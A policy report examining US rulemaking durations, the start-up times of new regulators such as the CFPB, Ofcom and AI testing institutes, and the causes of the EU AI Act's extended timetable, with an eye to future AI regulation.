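The Unified Agenda is the government's list of rules in preparation, normally published twice a year. The first two studies both use it, but their estimates differ by more than a year, partly because one reports a median and the other a mean. In the study in *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine, 46% of rules took less than a year, while 34 rules took more than five years and another six took more than ten. Those 40 rules raise the mean a great deal but barely affect the median. The researchers also included 22 rules that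 agencies had published before listing them in the Agenda, and without these the median is 440 days.

The two studies also come from groups with opposing views on regulation. The researchers writing for Cato, a libertarian think tank, argue that agencies face too few obstacles and call the slow rules outliers. Public Citizen campaigns for more protective rules and treats the slow ones as important. The slow rules deserve more attention for AI legislation, since a rule that restrains a few rich companies in a new field would probably be slow too.

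The mix of agencies in the sample affects the result as much as the choice of average. The Department of Health and Human Services issued 262 of the 736 rules in Weissman's figures and took 1.7 years on average. Many of its rules reset Medicare payments every year on a fixed calendar, which is very unlike regulating an industry for the first time. The other 474 rules averaged about 2.8 years, compared with 2.4 for the full sample. The EPA averaged 3.8 years and the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, 5.4. If the president signed an AI statute in January 2027 and its rules took 2.8 years, they would be final in the autumn of 2029.

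The starting point explains much of the gap between these numbers and the four-year average from 2009. In that study, GAO asked agencies when work on each rule had begun, so its figures include months or years that a public list can miss. In the extreme case, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on the labels doctors read took about 13 years from start to finish but less than five from proposal to final rule. The study covered only 16 rules, which GAO says do not represent all rules. The four-year average also gives equal weight to four agencies, whose own averages were about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the EPA and seven at the FDA.

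All five studies are biased towards short durations because they include only finished rules. Public Citizen found another 6,165 rulemakings that agencies had begun since 1996 and not completed, with an average age of 3.2 years. Agencies had abandoned some of these and were still working on others. None of the studies includes time in court after the final rule.

Differences between agencies are a better guide to how long a future AI rule would take than any overall average. The SEC's rules in the 2009 sample mostly concerned disclosure and procedure, such as what data mutual funds must report. OSHA must show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that employers in every affected industry can afford and carry out the remedy, and its staff often need employers' permission to visit workplaces. An AI rule that told developers how to publish their safety plans would resemble the SEC's rules,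 while one that set a limit on dangerous capabilities and required proof that the limit was needed and feasible would be more like OSHA's.

Deadlines also speed up rulemaking. The nine OSHA standards with timetables set by Congress or a court took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 months for the other 49. Congress had waived some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines don't explain the whole difference. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers rulemaking across the government from 1997 to 2014, finds that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when the statute sets a deadline.

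Internal reform has a poorer record. In 1998 the FAA set up new management committees, a rulemaking manual and a tracking system, and gave itself 450 days to get from the start of a project to a proposed rule. It issued 47% of its proposed rules within that time in the three years before the reform, and 19% in the three years after. GAO blamed shifting priorities, policy disputes that managers left unresolved until late in the process, and reforms that the FAA had only partly carried out.

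### Has rulemaking ossified?

Many scholars of administrative law think the slow cases reflect a general decline in rulemaking. According to the ossification thesis, courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies issue rules slowly or avoid issuing them. The law professor Thomas McGarity made the classic case for it in 1992. If the thesis is right, any new AI regulator would face the same problem.

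The best-known test of the ossification thesis, which holds that procedural requirements slow rulemaking, found little support for it. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990, comparing the years up to 1975, when rulemaking was supposedly easy, with the years after. The department still issued historically large numbers of rules after 1975, and did so fairly quickly. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), which covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, found signs that procedural requirements may speed rules up, though this effect seemed to fade or reverse as a proposal aged.

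Interior's record, however, is weak evidence about agencies whose rules cost powerful industries a lot of money. The department issued only 24 of the 736 economically significant rules in Public Citizen's data and took an average of 1.5 years on them, one of the shortest times of any department. Richard Pierce, a law professor who defends the ossification thesis, raises a different objection in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He argues that calling a process quick requires some idea of how long is too long, and that the people who know the agencies' work best think delay does serious harm.

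OSHA's standards took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, so its record does not clearly support either side. OSHA officials blamed delays on extra procedures, but also on changing political priorities and the strict test that courts apply to the agency's evidence. Public Citizen found that the average time for economically significant rules rose from 2.0 years among those finished in 2013 to 3.4 in 2015 and 3.8 in the first part of 2016. Some of the increase may be due to timing, because agencies tend to finish old projects before a president leaves office.

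On this evidence, US rulemaking as a whole has not stalled, and routine rules still move quickly. The claim that it has stalled holds up better for contested rules that need a lot of technical evidence. Cato Institute researchers observe that even complex rules can move when the White House cares about them. Agencies issued 61 major rules under the 2010 health-care and Dodd-Frank financial laws by the end of 2012, though some other Dodd-Frank rules were still unfinished in 2016. A determined administration could probably do the same for AI if it had the staff.

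### The fast routes

An agency can skip prior notice and comment if it has good cause, meaning that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must state its reasons in the published rule. It then usually issues an interim final rule, which can bind companies immediately. The agency takes comments after issuing the rule and may revise it later. With good cause, the agency can also waive the 30- and 60-day delays before a rule takes effect.

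Agencies can also use a direct final rule for uncontroversial changes. The agency announces when the rule will take effect, and must withdraw it if anyone sends an adverse comment before then. An AI company could therefore block any such rule it disliked by sending one.

Agencies use these routes regularly, but for a minority of major rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers the 1,177 major rules that agencies issued in the twelve years to January 2025. Agencies skipped the proposal stage for 128 of them, about 11%, issuing 116 as interim final rules and 12 as direct final rules. They claimed good cause for 82 of the interim final rules, or 71%. For 53, they cited other statutes that let them skip notice and comment, sometimes in addition to good cause.

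More than half of the 128 rules date from the peak of the pandemic. Agencies issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, compared with two to ten in an ordinary year. Fifty-five of the rules responded to COVID-19, and 30 of those came from the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses. Congress had told the Small Business Administration to write that program's rules without prior notice, so these figures show how fast an agency can hand out money when a statute removes that step. Companies sue over rules that impose costly duties on them but seldom over rules that offer loans.

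A closer precedent for AI is the No Surprises Act, which protects patients from unexpected medical bills. Congress passed it in December 2020, with its main protections taking effect in January 2022. Four agencies issued an interim rule in July 2021, less than seven months after the law. They skipped prior public comment because of the January date, arguing that the full process might have finished by then but would have left insurers and hospitals too little time to prepare. That autumn they issued a companion interim rule on how insurers and doctors should settle payment disputes. A federal court in Texas struck out parts of it the following February, partly because the agencies had skipped prior comment.

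Interim rules can also outlast the emergency that prompted them, since agencies never issued final versions of 64 of the 116. They tend to include less analysis too. Only a third of the interim rules that responded to COVID-19 included information on their economic effects, compared with 93% of those issued before and after the health emergency.

OSHA can also issue a temporary emergency standard without notice and comment if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. It must replace that standard with a permanent one within six months. OSHA used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of the nine standards, at least in part. In the last case, OSHA estimated that tighter asbestos limits would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the projection too uncertain to prove a grave danger within six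 months. GAO reports that OSHA's sister agency for mines issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and none was challenged in court. That agency knows its hazards well because it regulates one industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year.

OSHA did not use the power again until 2021. The Supreme Court blocked its rule on vaccination or testing at large employers in January 2022. On the same day, the Court allowed an interim rule requiring vaccination at many health-care facilities and accepted the Health Department's claim of good cause. The workplace rule failed because the Court doubted that OSHA's statute let it regulate a general health risk, which mattered more than how quickly the rule was issued.

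An AI agency would face a harder version of the asbestos problem, because much of the case for emergency rules on frontier models rests on forecasts of harm that has not yet happened. Courts may accept such forecasts more readily if Congress has declared the danger urgent in the statute or told the agency to issue interim rules.

### What has changed since 2024

In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency that wants to stretch an old law to cover AI therefore has more legal work to do before proposing a rule and a greater chance of losing in court afterwards. Congress can still let agencies define terms, and if it does so plainly in a new AI statute, the ruling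 should do less harm to rules under that statute. It is still hard to tell how much time the ruling has added or saved in practice.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal for every new one they issue, which discourages new rules. A February order extended White House review, conducted by OIRA, to most independent agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. The SEC's one-year average in the 2009 study came from rules that OIRA did not review, so an AI rule from one of these commissions may now take longer than that.

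Repeal, by contrast, is supposed to get faster. In February 2025 the president told agencies to look for unlawful rules, and in April he directed them to repeal such rules without notice and comment where they could claim good cause. Guidance in October told officials to streamline the review of deregulatory actions. GAO does not yet know how this will affect long-term trends. Skipping notice and comment carries the same legal risk for repealing a rule as for issuing one, because a court can reject the agency's claim of good cause.

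Agencies issued significant final rules more slowly in 2025 than in President Biden's first year, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats*. The 2026 Unified Agenda lists 2,518 active projects, almost 400 more than in spring 2025, according to the Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*. Of these, 985 had reached the final-rule stage. Many of the projects are repeals, so the total is weak evidence of how fast an agency would write rules that impose new duties.

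AI could shorten the drafting. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write draft rules, aiming to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The duration studies all stop by 2016, so they provide no evidence on whether such tools save time. If AI cut drafting to one month and answering comments to another, a major rule would probably still take 11 months, because two White House reviews at the 2025 pace take five months, a 60-day comment period takes two, and the 60-day delay for major rules takes two more. The White House could speed up its own reviews, perhaps also with AI, but the 60-day delay is required by statute.

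Faster drafting also helps agencies less when they lack facts. OSHA's staff spent years collecting evidence from workplaces, and employers could refuse to let them in. An AI regulator without the power to demand data from developers would face much the same problem.

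## How long does a new regulator need before it can do its job?

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, each imposed their first penalty under new powers about two years after the law that granted them. The CFPB was a new agency, while Ofcom had existed for two decades and had spent about three years preparing. Government institutes that test AI models started work much faster, but the British and American ones have no power to compel companies.

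In these cases, building the regulator was rarely what held up enforcement. Missing rules and missing legal powers caused more delay than missing staff.

### What has to come first

A new regulator first needs money and legal authority, because it cannot sign a lease or hire officials without them. The head of the agency, or a minister standing in, must delegate that authority in writing to named officials. The regulator next needs pay rules, since a job offer must include a salary and ordinary civil-service pay may be too low to attract specialists. Once staff arrive, they can write inspection procedures, set up computer systems and start talking to companies at the same time.

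An AI regulator that tests models itself needs secure facilities early as well. Developers will hesitate to hand an unreleased model to an office that might leak it, and tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon produce results that governments want to keep secret. Staff who run these tests need security clearance, which can take months.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

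Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act moved consumer-protection work from seven agencies to the bureau and gave it powers that no agency had held.

| Date | Months after enactment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 0 | President Obama signs the act |
| February 2011 | 7 | CFPB gets its own employees and an interim pay scale |
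| July 2011 | 12 | CFPB opens and starts examining banks |
| January 2012 | 17 | First director takes office |
| July 2012 | 24 | First penalty |
| January 2013 | 30 | CFPB issues its main mortgage rule |
| January 2014 | 42 | Mortgage rule takes effect |

Congress let the Treasury Secretary choose an opening date for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) six to twelve months after the law creating it was enacted, and allowed an extension to 18 months. He chose twelve. According to the CFPB's *Designated Transfer Date* (2010), the agency needed the time to hire people and to build a programme for inspecting payday lenders, debt collectors and similar firms, which no federal agency had supervised before.

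The CFPB opened on time largely by relying on other agencies for administration, computer systems and staff. Two months before the act passed, the Treasury commissioned a study of earlier agency start-ups, and it ran the new agency's administration for the first year. The CFPB's accounts stayed with a Treasury office, and its inspection records were to go on a computer system owned by a regulator that Congress was closing. Six days before the opening, the Treasury and Federal Reserve Inspectors General's *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011) reported that the agency had filled four of its six most senior posts below the director and 19 of the 35 at the next level. It had offered jobs to 349 officials at other regulators, and 172 had accepted so far. These recruits already knew how to examine a bank, so the CFPB could immediately put more than 100 staff to work on the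 111 largest institutions, as HousingWire reported.

Funding did not hold the CFPB back either. The act requires the Federal Reserve to fund the agency out of the Fed's own earnings, so it did not depend on Congress's annual budget votes. The CFPB expected to spend $143 million in fiscal year 2011 and $329 million in fiscal year 2012.

The director's post was much harder to fill, because Republican senators refused to confirm anyone until Congress changed the agency's structure. Without a director, the Treasury Secretary could use the powers transferred from other agencies but not most of the new ones, such as inspecting payday lenders and prohibiting unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In January 2012 President Obama appointed Richard Cordray without Senate confirmation, during what the White House treated as a recess, and the CFPB then announced its programme for supervising non-banks,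 according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Early Agenda of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. The Supreme Court later ruled that Obama had no power to make other appointments he had made the same day, but by then the Senate had confirmed Cordray.

Six months after Cordray arrived as director, the CFPB ordered Capital One to refund about $140 million to two million credit card customers and pay a $25 million penalty. Its examiners had found that the bank's call centres misled people into buying extra products. The order relied on the ban on deceptive practices, which the agency could not enforce until it had a director. The agency could act this quickly because its examiners were already inside the banks, the ban was broad enough to need no detailed rule, and Capital One agreed to settle.

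The mortgage rule took far longer, although the CFPB started from a version that, according to Mondaq, the Federal Reserve had proposed in May 2011. The CFPB finished the rule 20 months later and gave lenders a year to prepare. Lenders still complained that they could not keep up with its amendments. The agency opened after 12 months, but its main mortgage rule did not take effect until month 42.

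Governments can also dismantle regulators they have built. Since February 2025, the CFPB's leaders have issued stop-work orders, cancelled contracts and tried to cut much of its staff, and GAO has been examining whether it can still perform its legal duties.

### The Transportation Security Administration

A law signed in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, gave the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) one year to replace private passenger screeners with federal employees at every commercial airport. It had until the end of 2002 to do the same for baggage screening. The TSA started with 12 employees and had hired 56,267 screeners by the deadline, according to *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), an audit by the inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security.

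The law exempted the TSA from federal hiring rules, and its managers handed most of the recruitment to contractors and borrowed executives from companies such as FedEx. An industrial psychologist on the project told Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003) that writing job descriptions and designing tests for this kind of job usually takes about six months in the public sector, but the team did it in one. Working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, became normal. Meeting the deadline was still a close call. In mid-July 2002, with four months left, the TSA had hired only 2,475 of the 33,000 passenger screeners it then needed, according to GAO.

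Hiring this quickly was expensive. The TSA signed its main recruitment contract before it knew how many screeners it wanted, and soon afterwards told the contractor to set up about 150 temporary testing centres instead of using the contractor's own. The contract's cost rose from $104 million to $741 million, or about $13,000 for each screener hired. Government auditors found inadequate documentation for $298 million of the contractor's expenses.

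The TSA shows what a government can do when it waives its own hiring rules and ignores the cost, but it is a poor precedent for hiring at an AI regulator. Screening was an existing job that took about 110 hours to learn, and private screeners kept the checkpoints open while the TSA recruited. An AI regulator might need only a few hundred people, but many of those who can evaluate a frontier model work for the companies it would supervise. A bigger recruitment contract would not produce more qualified evaluators within a year, though freedom to pay them properly would help.

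### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

In 2020 the British government confirmed that Ofcom would enforce a planned law on harmful online content, and Ofcom began hiring at once. By March 2023, seven months before the law passed as the Online Safety Act, Ofcom had 346 people working on online safety and had spent about £56 million, according to *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The government let Ofcom pay for this out of radio licence fees that would otherwise have gone to the Treasury.

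The drawback of starting early was that the law kept changing while Ofcom prepared for it. While the bill was in Parliament, the government added duties on fraudulent advertising and children's access to pornography, and rewrote what had been core duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults. Ofcom's estimate of the extra staff it would need rose from almost 350 in 2020 to more than 450 by February 2023. A regulator that starts early will waste some work, but in Ofcom's case this seems minor compared with the benefit of having most of its staff in place on the day the act passed.

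Even so, Ofcom could not enforce the act for another 17 months. Providers' duties became enforceable only after Ofcom had consulted industry and the public and published the relevant codes and guidance, which came to more than 40 documents in all. The first codes became enforceable in March 2025, 36 months after the government introduced the bill. The EU's Digital Services Act took a similar time, 38 months.

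By October 2025 Ofcom had opened 21 investigations and issued its first fine (Ofcom, 2025). It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, including its assessment of the risks from illegal content. Digital Policy Alert dates the start of the investigation to 10 June, the provisional decision to 13 August and the fine to 13 October. The process took four months, partly because the law gives companies a chance to respond before a final decision. Ofcom also got some results without fines. Two file-sharing services installed software that detects images of child sexual abuse after it raised concerns, and several others blocked British users.

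By March 2026, 4chan owed £520,000 in fines and was refusing to pay, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. Large AI developers would find it harder to refuse, since several have offices in London and many British customers. Ofcom thinks that more than 100,000 online services may fall under the act it enforces, and it plans to closely supervise only the 20 or so largest and riskiest. Perhaps a dozen or two companies build frontier models, so an AI regulator could watch all of them with a much smaller staff.

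### The AI institutes and the EU AI Office

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 out of a taskforce that had started with £100 million and spent the previous months recruiting researchers. The institute published its first results, on five unnamed models, in May 2024. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That December, the institute wrote that its first report on AI trends drew on two years of testing, so the tests must have begun almost as soon as the institute did.

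The institute has more than 150 staff, according to an undated opinion piece in European Business Review, and in October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Narayan, Britain's AI minister, cited the institute's tests in Parliament (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026), saying that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models had exceeded that trend.

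The institute cannot demand access to a model, so it tests what companies agree to show it. This may soon change, because in October the government proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Companies that now cooperate with it as a research partner may become more guarded if its findings can be used to punish them.

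The American institute also dates from November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and does not regulate. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had no director until February 2024 and no formal access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until that August. It took a year to publish its first test of a model, twice as long as the British institute took. That test, published in November 2024, covered an Anthropic system that the two institutes had examined together before its release.

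CAISI's budget was $11 million in 2026, and the administration has asked Congress for $28 million for 2027, according to slides from NIST (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 in total, $11 million would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for computing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and calls that too little for the work CAISI has been given. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

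An advisory body also depends on the goodwill of its own government. In a letter published in June 2026, Republican Senator Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). It is unclear how far any such order went. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released ten days before the letter, but outsiders learn nothing about American models from it.

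The EU's AI Office is the only one of the three AI bodies with powers of its own. The European Commission created it inside its digital department in January 2024, about six months before the AI Act entered into force, so its staff are on the Commission's payroll. That spring the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Two years later it had just over 140, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The opinion piece in European Business Review claims that Britain has five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI, but that ratio is only right if the EU figure covers a single unit of about 30 people and leaves out most of the AI Office.

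Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, require access to models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Access can include source code, and refusing it can bring a fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Before August the office could only ask companies to cooperate. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed European politicians in the spring, the EU's cybersecurity agency could get access only because Anthropic offered it.

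Christoph considers the office badly understaffed for its new role. He cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit has today. The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act was larger and had colleagues with years of experience in competition cases, yet its case against X took two years.

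### Why testing starts sooner than enforcement

The table compares the routes, counting months from the law or decision that created the body or gave it new duties. The TSA is missing because its deadline was for hiring, not enforcement.

| Body | Route | First useful output | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | New agency | Bank examinations, month 12 | Month 24 |
| Ofcom | New duties for an old agency | Enforceable codes, month 17 | Month 24 |
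| EU AI Office | New unit in an old institution | Guidelines on banned uses of AI, month 12 | Impossible before month 30 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Advisory body | Published model tests, month 6 | No power to penalise |
| CAISI | Advisory body | Published model test, month 12 | No power to penalise |

The CFPB, a new agency, was no slower than Ofcom, an established one, even though the count leaves out about three years that Ofcom spent preparing. The CFPB compensated by using inherited examiners and existing consumer law. The size of their penalties differed more than their speed. Within two years the CFPB had penalised a major bank for cheating its customers, while Ofcom had fined a message board for not replying to it.

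Testing a model takes skilled people, computers and access from a willing developer, all of which a government can arrange without passing a law. A poor test can be repeated, so an institute can start with a dozen researchers and one cooperative company and improve as it goes.

A regulator can penalize a company only after a series of steps, most of which have to happen in order. The duty must be in force and clear enough for the company to know whether it is breaking it. Investigators with the legal power to demand evidence must then collect enough for the penalty to survive an appeal, and the company must have a chance to respond before the regulator decides. For example, the AI Office normally asks for information first, tests the model itself if the answers are insufficient, and can order changes if it finds a breach or a serious risk, with room for negotiation along the way. Doubling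 the staff would speed up evidence gathering but would not shorten the time the company is given to respond.

This makes advisory bodies useful to a later regulator, even though they lack powers themselves. If Congress gave CAISI enforcement powers, as some would like, the new regulator would already have testers, methods and working relations with the main developers, which took the American institute about a year to establish. It would still need investigators, lawyers, procedures for penalising companies and duties to enforce. These would take longer to establish, because NIST has little experience of any of them.

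## Why did the EU AI Act's timetable stretch to 2028?

The last of the AI Act's main duties will begin to apply in August 2028, about 87 months after the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. Negotiation and adoption took 39 of those months. The act then gave companies up to 36 months to prepare, and in 2026 Parliament and the Council added 12 more, mainly because companies were still waiting for overdue technical standards.

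The rules for general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models, applied sooner. Developers have had legal duties since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to fine them since August 2026.

### The timetable, step by step

The act regulates AI systems according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Some high-risk systems stand alone, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

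The Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. Parliament and the Council added it to the Commission's proposal during the negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and ChatGPT's release midway through the negotiations did much to shape it.

| Date | Months after proposal | What happened or applies |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | 0 | Commission proposes the act |
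| 9 December 2023 | 32 | Parliament and the Council reach a political deal |
| 1 August 2024 | 39 | Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | 45 | Bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | 51 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | 63 | Transparency duties apply; AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | 79 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
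| 2 August 2028 | 87 | Rules for high-risk systems in products apply |

The act's first bans bound companies from February 2025, but no authority could fine anyone under the act for breaking them until August 2025, when its chapter on penalties began to apply. Developers of general-purpose models could not be fined until a year after their duties began. The lead time before fines were possible was therefore 51 months for the bans and 63 for general-purpose models. It will be 79 and 87 months for the two groups of high-risk systems.

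Postponing the high-risk rules also increases the number of systems they may never reach, because a system already on the market when its rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set the new high-risk dates, selling a single unit in time exempts every later unit of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, 111 months after the Act was proposed.

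### Negotiation and the planned phase-in

According to European Sources Online, the Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, nearly 20 months after the proposal, and Parliament agreed its own on 14 June 2023, nearly 26 months after the proposal. Both institutions had positions on the Digital Services Act only 13 months after it was proposed. Parliament's committees spent the first eight months settling which of them would lead on the AI Act, and its members then tabled more than 3,000 amendments.

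The trilogues took six months, and another eight passed between the deal and entry into force. The act took 38 months from proposal to signature, more than twice the 17-month average for files that finished at first reading in the same Parliament. It was the first law of its kind and covered almost every industry.

The next stage was deliberately slow. The act gave companies six months to prepare for the bans, a year for the duties on general-purpose AI, two years for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems and three years for the rules on high-risk systems in products. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027.

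This order made sense because a company can stop social scoring without technical guidance, but a provider that must make its system "robust" needs to know how robust is enough. The maker of a medical device may also need an independent body to check the result.

### The late standards

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to supply the detail. When the Commission cites one of their standards in the Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators must start by assuming the company meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but a company without them has to work out for itself what the law requires and defend its answer to a regulator.

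In May 2023, more than a year before the act entered into force, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, which would have left providers of stand-alone systems 15 months to put them into practice. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025). In April 2025 they said publicly that the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, Euronews, 2025). In its June decision, the Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

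The committee drafting the standards explained the delay to national officials that September, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Delegates from more than 20 countries had to reach consensus, and many of the experts were new to drafting standards. The work had also started early, under a request based on a draft law that Parliament and the Council were still changing, so the Commission had to replace the request in 2025 to match the final text.

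A finished draft standard normally still has to pass through a working group, a public enquiry and a formal vote before publication. The European Commission must then check whether the standard accurately reflects the law before it can cite it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, set out in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. Any draft that did well in its public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next edition. The target was the last quarter of 2026.

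The first standard written for the act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), 38 months after the request. European Parliament Research dates its publication as a harmonised standard to October and says the rest are still in development. The risk-management standard was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), so it will probably miss the end-of-year target.

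### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act before its high-risk rules began to apply. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that when those rules applied would depend on whether standards and other support were ready. Once the Commission confirmed that they were, companies would have six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve for systems in products. If that confirmation never came, the rules would apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products.

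Parliament and the Council replaced this mechanism with fixed dates in their May 2026 deal, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They chose the latest dates the Commission's version would have allowed. Fixed dates let companies plan, but they also mean the public can't be protected earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the stand-alone rules would have begun to apply. It met that deadline only because it took effect three days after publication instead of the usual twenty.

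The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, about a fifth of the time the AI Act took. It was a much smaller law, and both institutions had a reason to hurry, because otherwise the old date would have arrived with hardly any standards in place. Legislators rarely have such a deadline when they consider a law that imposes new costs on companies.

The preamble to the Omnibus also cites delays in setting up national authorities. The act required each member state to name, by August 2025, the bodies that would supervise AI companies and approve the independent assessors for high-risk systems. Where a government had not done so, companies had no national regulator to ask for guidance. The Omnibus moves some of this work to the AI Office in Brussels, making it the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of AI within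 the largest online platforms.

Parliament and the Council also used the Omnibus to make some rules stricter. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, four months after the Omnibus entered into force. Lawmakers could define the ban in the law, so companies did not have to wait for a technical standard.

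### The quicker track for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models also lacked harmonised standards. Instead, the act let the AI Office organise a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security.

Drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI began on 30 September 2024, with close to a thousand participants. Thirteen independent experts chaired the work and wrote the text, and published three drafts by March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after drafting began and ten weeks after the act's deadline of 2 May. The Commission endorsed it on 1 August, the day before developers' duties began to apply. Developers had three weeks with the final text, although the drafts had shown them most of its content.

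The code took nine months, a quarter of the time that CEN and CENELEC needed to publish their first standard. Its chairs consulted widely but did not need anyone's agreement, whereas the standards committee needed a consensus among national delegations. The code also concerns a small number of developers doing roughly the same thing, while the high-risk standards have to suit software for hiring and for medical devices, from companies of every size.

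The code has less legal force than a standard would, because it does not give a presumption of conformity, though a developer can still rely on it to show compliance. European Parliament Research says that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. If it does, CEN and CENELEC may well take years to write them too, but developers' duties are already in force and do not depend on those standards.

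Supervision was also simpler, because the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, while the high-risk rules depend on authorities in 27 countries. Even so, the act withheld the office's power to fine until a year after the duties began. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this probably matters little for frontier models because developers replace them often.

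The usual count, from the original proposal, also makes this track look slower than it was. It gives 63 months until developers faced possible fines, but nobody had proposed these rules for the first two years. Parliament's position of June 2023 was the first negotiating text with specific duties for developers of what it called foundation models. Counting from then, developers had legal duties after 26 months and faced possible fines after 38, the same total as the Digital Services Act.

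### How much did each cause contribute?

The stages add up as follows for the two groups of high-risk systems, in months:

| Stage | Stand-alone systems | Systems in products |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and adoption | 39 | 39 |
| Planned phase-in | 24 | 36 |
| Postponement | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 79 | 87 |

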